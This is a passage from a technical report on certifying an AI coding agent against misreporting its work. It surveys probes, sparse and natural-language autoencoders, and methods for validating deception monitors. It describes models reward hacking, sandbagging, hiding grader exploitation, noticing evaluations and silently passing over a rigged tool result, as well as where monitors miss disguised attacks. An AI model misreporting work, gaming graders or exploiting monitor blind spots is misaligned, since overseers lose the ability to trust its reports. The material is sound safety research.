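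The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the team chose each winning probe using the same data it was scored on. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested on the other half, the same probe came first again 45% of the time. They also generated new test sets in which they knew the type of deception in advance, and the probe matched to that type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases. Matching therefore helps, but less reliably than the headline gain suggests.

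The default probe, which is generic, scored 0.374 on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe classifies honesty as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly, but even the best specialised probe scored only 0.697 on the whole dataset.

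Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So Gemma's activations contain information that separates the honest and deceptive cases in each set, and the difficulty is finding a direction that also works on deception the probe wasn't trained on. For model M, this favours a probe built for misreports about coding work. Natarajan and colleagues tested only conversation and question-answering, and leave open whether their results extend to agents.

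### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing the task as intended. It is closer to M's situation, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests often has something to misreport. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested three strong open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking rates of 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire's definition seems broad, since its examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a solution from memory.

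Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, it looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers tuning computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information for later use. The direction seems to capture a general idea of gaming a measure, since neither text is about an AI agent passing coding tests. But both texts only describe cheating, so a probe based on this direction might flag a model that is merely discussing the subject.

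Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that a language model missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a less favourable result for hacks that can be verified from the output. In that experiment, training mostly produced low-effort, obvious hacks that a check of the output catches anyway, and almost never produced the subtle hacks for which a probe would be most useful. The two results are compatible. Before building a probe, M's developer should find out how many misreports an ordinary check of the logs would catch.

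### A production case at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the monitors that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing Gemini. The probes read the user's request, so they detect misuse by people and provide no evidence about the model's own aims. Security experts could label many of the requests directly, which is much harder to do for a model's intentions. The engineering is still relevant because few other studies test probes on such varied data.

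Long prompts caused the worst failures. The team trained on short prompts and tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some with an attack hidden among harmless code. In the table, the attention probe learns a weight for each token, and the window probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The last row shows a language model that reads the request's text.

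| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

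The monitor in the first row missed nearly every long attack, even though its weighted error was only 6.2%. Certifying a monitor with a single number is therefore risky. Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

The "disguised attacks" column covers requests that another Gemini model rewrote as innocent-looking stories. The window probe, which the team selected for further tests, missed 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. In their main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have slightly lower weighted errors than any probe trained only on short prompts, although they say in places that their best probes beat language-model classifiers.

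Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Gemini computes its activations anyway, and the team estimates that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The two can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. A certificate for such a system would have to give the error rate of the whole cascade and name the second model, since an update to either model could change the result.

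### Probes without labels

Someone who labels examples of deception has to know when the model is lying, which is often the very thing in question. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, avoids labels by using logic. The researcher takes a statement and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. The probe gives them scores p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so a few labelled statements are still needed to find out whether a high score means "true" or "false". The probe could also learn some other property that only one of the two copies has.

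In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) test whether CCS scores stay coherent when a statement is reversed. They pair a safe statement with a harmful counterpart and add "Yes" and "No" to each, which gives four scores. Their contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If each statement's "Yes" and "No" scores add up to 1, "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of 0.77, which is high because the probe scores both opposites as likely true. "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of 0.20.

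Another of their measures, polar consistency, compares the "Yes" score of each statement with the "No" score of its opposite. It averages the squared differences and makes the result negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. Perfect agreement scores zero, but so does a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so this measure should be read alongside the contradiction index.

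Neither measure distinguishes good values from bad ones. Both are zero if the probe gives 1 to the safe statement with "Yes" and the harmful one with "No", and 0 to the other two. Both are still zero if all four scores are reversed, so that the harmful statement is scored as true. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the scores separate safe from harmful statements, which requires labels.

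The method was tested on 16 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. In a control, a meaningless marker replaced the word "not". The results got worse for models whose representations had seemed well aligned, which suggests that the probe had been responding to the negation in those models. Even so, what a model represents as true is poor evidence of how it will act. Model M could represent "the task failed" as true and still report success.

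### Features and single neurons

A monitor could watch individual neurons, which are single entries in some of a model's internal vectors. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only k neurons. With k set to 1, the probe finds the neuron that best predicts a property. Some neurons seemed to respond to a single concept, but according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), the researchers warned that conclusive proof of this was out of reach. The same paper describes a study in which changing about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safe behaviour, but those neurons overlapped significantly with the ones involved in helpfulness. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* disables neurons in rounds, because backup neurons can take over when the first ones stop working. A monitor that watches one neuron could therefore miss behaviour that continues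 through others.

As Anthropic puts the underlying difficulty, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of features,

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec h + b_dec. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. Nobody has to label anything in advance, but a person or another model then has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

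Features are useful for investigating a model after something has gone wrong. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning to find the features that changed most, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. A monitor can also use features. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes linear classifiers that use them to estimate reward hacking token by token, before the model has finished its answer. But a sparse autoencoder may never have learned a feature for the concept an auditor needs, so the lack of an active "deception" feature is weak evidence that the model is honest.

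### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a short text about it, z. The activation reconstructor receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

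‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructor's version, AR(z).

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given a raw activation, so the team first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would explain none. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

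The training objective doesn't reward readable text or true statements, so the two modules could have developed a private code. To test for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Confabulation is a more serious problem. The explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For a text on Korean royal history, for instance, an explanation may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody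 can check a claim about what the model intended in the same way.

One of their cases is close to the claim on M's certificate. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations indicated that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the causes of an output confirmed the early calculation. M's certificate would have to define "knowingly" to settle whether this counts as knowingly misreporting.

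The team also used the explanations to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation for any of those tokens described the situation as a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The share of such responses rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. They advise using these rates only for comparison, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time.

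In a harder test, an auditing agent investigated a model organism based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Artificial documents about a fictional research paper had taught the model that the automated graders used in training share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the graders.

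Agents with the natural language autoencoder could win without any access to the organism's training data. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents about the fictional paper, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

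Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of grader bias. The output from a version of the natural language autoencoder that read a later layer also mentioned specific biases but never the graders. An auditor who had used only that version would have missed the root cause, and nothing in the output would have shown that it was missing.

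### What each method needs and produces

| Method | Labels | Cost | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the property | Very low | A score |
| Contrast-consistent search | None for training, a few to interpret the score | Very low | A score for how true a statement seems |
| Single neuron | Examples to find the neuron | Very low | One number |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but features need naming afterwards | High to train, moderate to run | A list of active features |
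| Natural language autoencoder | None for the property, but model-written summaries to start training | Very high | A text that may contain false claims |

Natural language autoencoders, in the last row, take a lot of compute to train and run, which limits how much an auditor can examine. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe can score every token of all 20,000 of M's tasks, so an auditor might use the probe to find suspicious passages and the autoencoder to generate possible explanations of them.

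A certificate still needs labels when the monitor uses a method that trains without them. Any such method can become a detector with a rule that turns its output into a yes or no, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for evaluation awareness. Their automated grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which measures how well the grader classifies explanations. To measure how often the detector is right about the model, a certifier needs cases in which the model's actual state is already known.

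## Checking that the monitor measures what it is named for

Suppose M's developer trains a probe on 300 tasks where M misreported its work and 300 where it reported honestly. Most of the misreports follow failures, so their logs contain error messages, while most of the honest reports follow successes. A probe that responded only to error messages would do well on this dataset. In use, it would flag M's honest reports of failure and miss M's false claims to have run tests.

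Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the property it is named for. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset can't establish construct validity, because error messages accompany misreports in those examples too.

Probes for harmful requests show how common the problem is, since anyone can check the labels by reading the requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on safe questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and found false-positive rates of 40–80%. Adding such questions to the training set helps only partly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a dataset that contains them, and tested the probes on prompts by other authors. The probes still flagged roughly a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.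 A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

A stricter test keeps the subject the same and varies the purpose, since a criminal and a security analyst may ask about the same malware. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) runs this test with 70 harmful and 70 legitimate requests, and concludes that probes can detect risk but can't evaluate context. The equivalent for M would be pairs of reports on the same failed task, one honest and one false.

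### Finding cases with a known answer

Building such pairs for deception requires knowing when a model is deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. The paper focuses on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Simpler kinds, such as flattery, can also do harm, but developers can measure those from behaviour, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement.

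An opossum plays dead reflexively when threatened, without any plan to change what the predator believes, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. They raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, so a probe's success on those models may be weak evidence that it detects strategic deception. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, researchers need to change the situation, especially what the other party seems to believe, and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

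Role-play causes a different ambiguity. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They admit that asking may have drawn its attention to how artificial the prompts were.

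A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make it say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini really did take itself to be Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

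They consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clear when the model writes that it intends to deceive, but they count any deception it doesn't write about as honest. A probe that passed a test using these labels might detect only the written statement of intent. Developers can instead train a false belief into a model, but then they have to check that the model really holds it, which is the original problem. A detector could also target statements the model believes to be false. Developers would then not need to know the model's intentions, but they would still need to know what it believes.

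M's certificate takes this last approach because it covers knowingly false reports. M is also an agent, and Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may provide better cases because their actions can contradict their words. If the log shows a failed test and M reports a pass, the report is false. If M also tried to fix the code after the failure, it is hard to argue that M hadn't noticed it. A few hundred cases like this would be more useful to a certifier than thousands of scripted lies, although they would cover only misreports that leave a trace in the log.

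### When two labels coincide

Even with perfect labels, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the truth is always known, because the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

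| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on those trials to predict either one produces exactly the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 for the bit scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and its training data can't determine whether it should be called a truth detector or a detector of the prescribed answer.

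Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials, using the true bit as the label in every case. Some of the models had learned to lie through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for deceiving rivals, while others had only been instructed to deceive them. The scores are AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
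| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 shows that the true bit could still be read from Gemma. Without that result, the 0.006 could be mistaken for a sign that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Mistral, by contrast, gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so it was wrong about half the time.

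Jayabahu points out that the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The probe might also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test that, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with one the model had to work out by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on an instructed Gemma model was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is good evidence against simple copying. But three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to lie about an inferred bit only to rivals failed, so the main result still depends on experiments with stated bits.

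Several hypotheses about why the ally-trained probe goes wrong also failed. Whether the model had learned to lie through rewards or was following an instruction didn't explain the errors. On Llama, the probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. In eight pairs from other model families, matched so that both models always lied to rivals and never to allies, the probe scored 0.000 on both models. The rate of lying didn't predict the score either. The probe scored 0.970 on an instructed Mistral model that lied to every rival, although this model also told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The model's confidence in its answers also failed to predict the score.

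Checking the probe on honest cases would not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu worded the instructions to Llama in 14 different ways and trained a new ally probe for each. On one wording, the new probe and an older one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986.

This matters for the instruction-pair recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The label there records which instruction the model received, and has nothing to do with whether the inserted statement is true. If the model writes its own answers instead, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" at a rate of

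γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the share of lies under that instruction. One Llama model lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives a γ of 0.785. If γ is 1, no amount of data from that setup can show whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

Jayabahu also trained probes on several wordings of the instructions and tested whether, on a new wording, they could distinguish deceptive instructions the model obeyed from ones it didn't. Only two of the five wordings produced enough cases of both. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 on one and 0.080 on the other. M's developer should therefore include tasks where M was told to misreport and didn't, and tasks where M misreported without being told to. Tasks of the second kind are hard to find for a model that nobody has yet caught misreporting.

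### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also do well because it has learned the task from its labels, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags, which it could only do by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

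A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents, because it could learn a meaningless task nearly as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech.

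Later papers disputed how well the control task isolates the probe's own ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is only a rough guide to how much the probe has memorised.

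A more targeted control shuffles the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's hidden states during its written reasoning. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

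M's developer could shuffle the labels among tasks with similar numbers of error messages. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the real one, the real one would probably be detecting error messages. But this test requires someone to suspect error messages first. Fully random labels wouldn't reveal this problem or the one with Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, because in both cases the probe detects something real in the activations.

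### Text-only baselines

A certificate that cites white-box evidence should show that the probe provides information that the text alone doesn't. A common baseline for this is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes typically reached a useful AUROC of 0.65 within the first 5% of the model's layers. But a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, so the early probe results don't establish that the model already recognises what it doesn't know.

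The baseline has to be tested on new data too. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the harmfulness probes beat a text classifier on XSTest by an average of 0.149 to 0.203 AUC, depending on the model family. The probes' advantage shrank on the prompts by other authors.

If a text classifier performs as well as M's probe, the developer could use the classifier instead, and an auditor could run it without access to M's weights. But a classifier based on word counts is easy to beat. A language model that reads M's whole log and report is a stronger baseline, and a buyer would probably use one if the probe weren't available. Even a probe that outperforms the language model might be detecting some internal signal other than dishonesty.

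### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

Testing a probe on a kind of deception absent from its training data can show that it learned something specific to the training scenarios. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, 0.706 when the model first reported the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these test sets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these kinds of deception.

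The researchers then looked for the part of the activations that carries over to the new setting. They broke the role-play activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the probe's results on labelled examples from the new setting, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed close to one trained on the new setting.

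A developer who had those labelled examples could just train on them, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each component, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring role-play examples, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings.

| Test set | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with labels from the test setting |
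| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report of the insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The language model's descriptions suggest that the original probe did badly because two of the components it relied on most seemed to respond largely to an explicit "No" as opposed to an admission. A component that transferred better contrasted deflecting a question with giving details. The experiment covers only one model and one training set, and 0.662 is still too low for a monitor.

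These scores also leave out the hardest cases. GPT-4o labelled the 1,995 responses across the four datasets, and Yoo and Skapars removed the 766 it labelled ambiguous. A deployed monitor would have to score those too.

A general direction for deception may not exist. Smith and colleagues expect the reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms inside the model. Success on one unfamiliar kind is therefore encouraging, but a certificate should list the kinds on which the probe succeeded rather than certify the probe for deception in general.

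### Intervening on the direction

A model may contain information that it doesn't use, as the test-aware honest model did in the earlier toy example. To test whether a real model uses the information a probe reads, researchers can add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Jayabahu did this on the rewarded Gemma model, the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. Jayabahu also compared both probes' directions on an instructed Gemma model, using rival trials where the bit was 1. The mixed probe was the better truth detector, but its direction had much less influence on the model's answers. Depending on the size and sign of the multiple, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed probe's direction and from 16% to 93% with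 the ally-trained probe's direction.

A large effect doesn't show what the direction represents either. In some experiments, a push that made the model more truthful when the bit was 1 made it less truthful when the bit was 0. The push may have made one answer more likely, whether or not it was true.

Removing a direction can mislead in the opposite way, because the information may remain in the activations. Jayabahu deleted a direction and the model's behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe could still recover the bit from what was left, with an AUROC of 1.000. The unchanged behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the information. Anyone who reports that a deletion had no effect should first show that it removed the information.

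A monitor doesn't strictly need to read something the model uses. Smith and colleagues allow that a useful deception signal might be a by-product of deceiving. Such a signal could support the detection claim on M's certificate as long as it accompanies misreports. It wouldn't explain why M misreports, and further training could remove it without making M more honest.

### Pass marks set in advance

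Each of these checks involves choices about layers, thresholds and datasets, and a developer who tries enough combinations will find one that passes. Preregistration limits this by recording the hypotheses and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Ghosh and colleagues did this for their study of 30 combinations of model and question set. To pass, a probe had to meet four conditions:

- reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 at some layer
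- beat probes trained on 20 random shuffles of the labels
- beat the TF-IDF classifier
- score between 0.40 and 0.60 on the embedding of the last prompt token, before the model has done any computation on the question

The last condition is a check for leaks, since that embedding contains no information about the particular question. One combination scored 0.634 in that condition, and the researchers excluded it.

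The results contradicted two of the researchers' five hypotheses, partly supported one, and did not support another. The researchers had no usable data for the fifth. Researchers are less likely to report results like these when they can change the question afterwards. The partly supported hypothesis was that probes become informative at earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning problems. It passed its preregistered test on five layers, but a different statistical test gave p = 0.052. The researchers then tested 21 layers and got a clearer result. They label this test a follow-up because they designed it after seeing the first result.

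The pass marks let a probe pass by beating the text classifier at any layer, although the hypothesis was about the layer where the probe first became informative. At that layer, 12 of the 24 probes that passed in the follow-up did not beat the classifier. Testing more layers also made probes more likely to pass by chance. One combination that had failed with five layers passed with 21, although its probe was based on 16 examples and scored 0.33 on the separate test set. To avoid these problems, M's developer should name one layer, one threshold and a minimum recall at a 1% false-positive rate in advance, then test the probe against them on cases that weren't used to choose it.

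### Several explanations for one network

Some researchers doubt that checks like these can ever single out one account of what a network is doing. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own.

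The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Causal tests didn't single out one explanation either. The researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR by looking for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

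One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided researchers say what the explanation is for. They also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. They concede that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think anyone who says so should show why the problem would disappear.

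Other researchers think some explanations are better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, and that such explanations are falsifiable. Researchers can therefore reject bad explanations, but more than one may remain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting their regularities. In the XOR experiments, however, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

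Lee and Kondor offer a partial reply for probes. Their theorem about models with identical outputs has an approximate version, in which, under some technical conditions, models with similar outputs have roughly aligned activations at the final layer. The information a linear probe can read there is therefore less arbitrary than the XOR results might suggest. The theorem doesn't determine which algorithm in the earlier layers produced those activations.

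How much this matters for M depends on the claim. The detection claim requires only a probe with the stated error rates, so it could be compatible with several explanations of why the probe works. A claim that M has no hidden goal is an explanation of M's behaviour, so rival explanations directly cast doubt on it. When two explanations predict different behaviour on some input, testers can run that input, as Jayabahu did with the rival trials. But testers can't distinguish the explanations this way if they differ only on inputs that nobody thinks to try, such as a prompt containing a password the testers don't know.

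## Working out how strong a guarantee the numbers allow

Suppose M's developer has checked the probe, fixed its threshold and then tested it on 300 new, correctly labelled misreports, and the probe caught all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. A probe that misses one misreport in 500 would catch all 300 more than half the time.

If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

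p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test of 300 cases produces no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%, because with any higher miss rate, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. When the number of cases, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses |
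| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The same formula applies to other failures, including harmful outputs. A one-in-a-million chance per query is a reasonable target for harmful outputs, because language models answer billions of queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model meeting this target would still produce about one harmful output a day at a million queries a day.

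M's certificate requires much less, a recall of at least 80%, but the probe has to catch more than 80% of the test cases to support that figure. If it catches 240 of 300 misreports, the 95% lower limit on its recall is only about 76%. It has to catch at least 252 for the lower limit to reach 80%.

### What counts as an independent case

Ten attempts at the same coding task share a prompt and probably a bug, so they provide less evidence than ten separate tasks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that error rates should refer to the unit on which an alarm costs someone time, usually a whole task. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of p each time it scores something, and scores an innocent task n times, the chance of at least one false alarm is

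1 − (1 − p)^n

when the errors are independent. A 5% rate becomes 40% over ten scores. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the rate for the task could be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). For M, a 1% false-positive rate on each of 20 steps could mean a false alarm on 18% of honest tasks.

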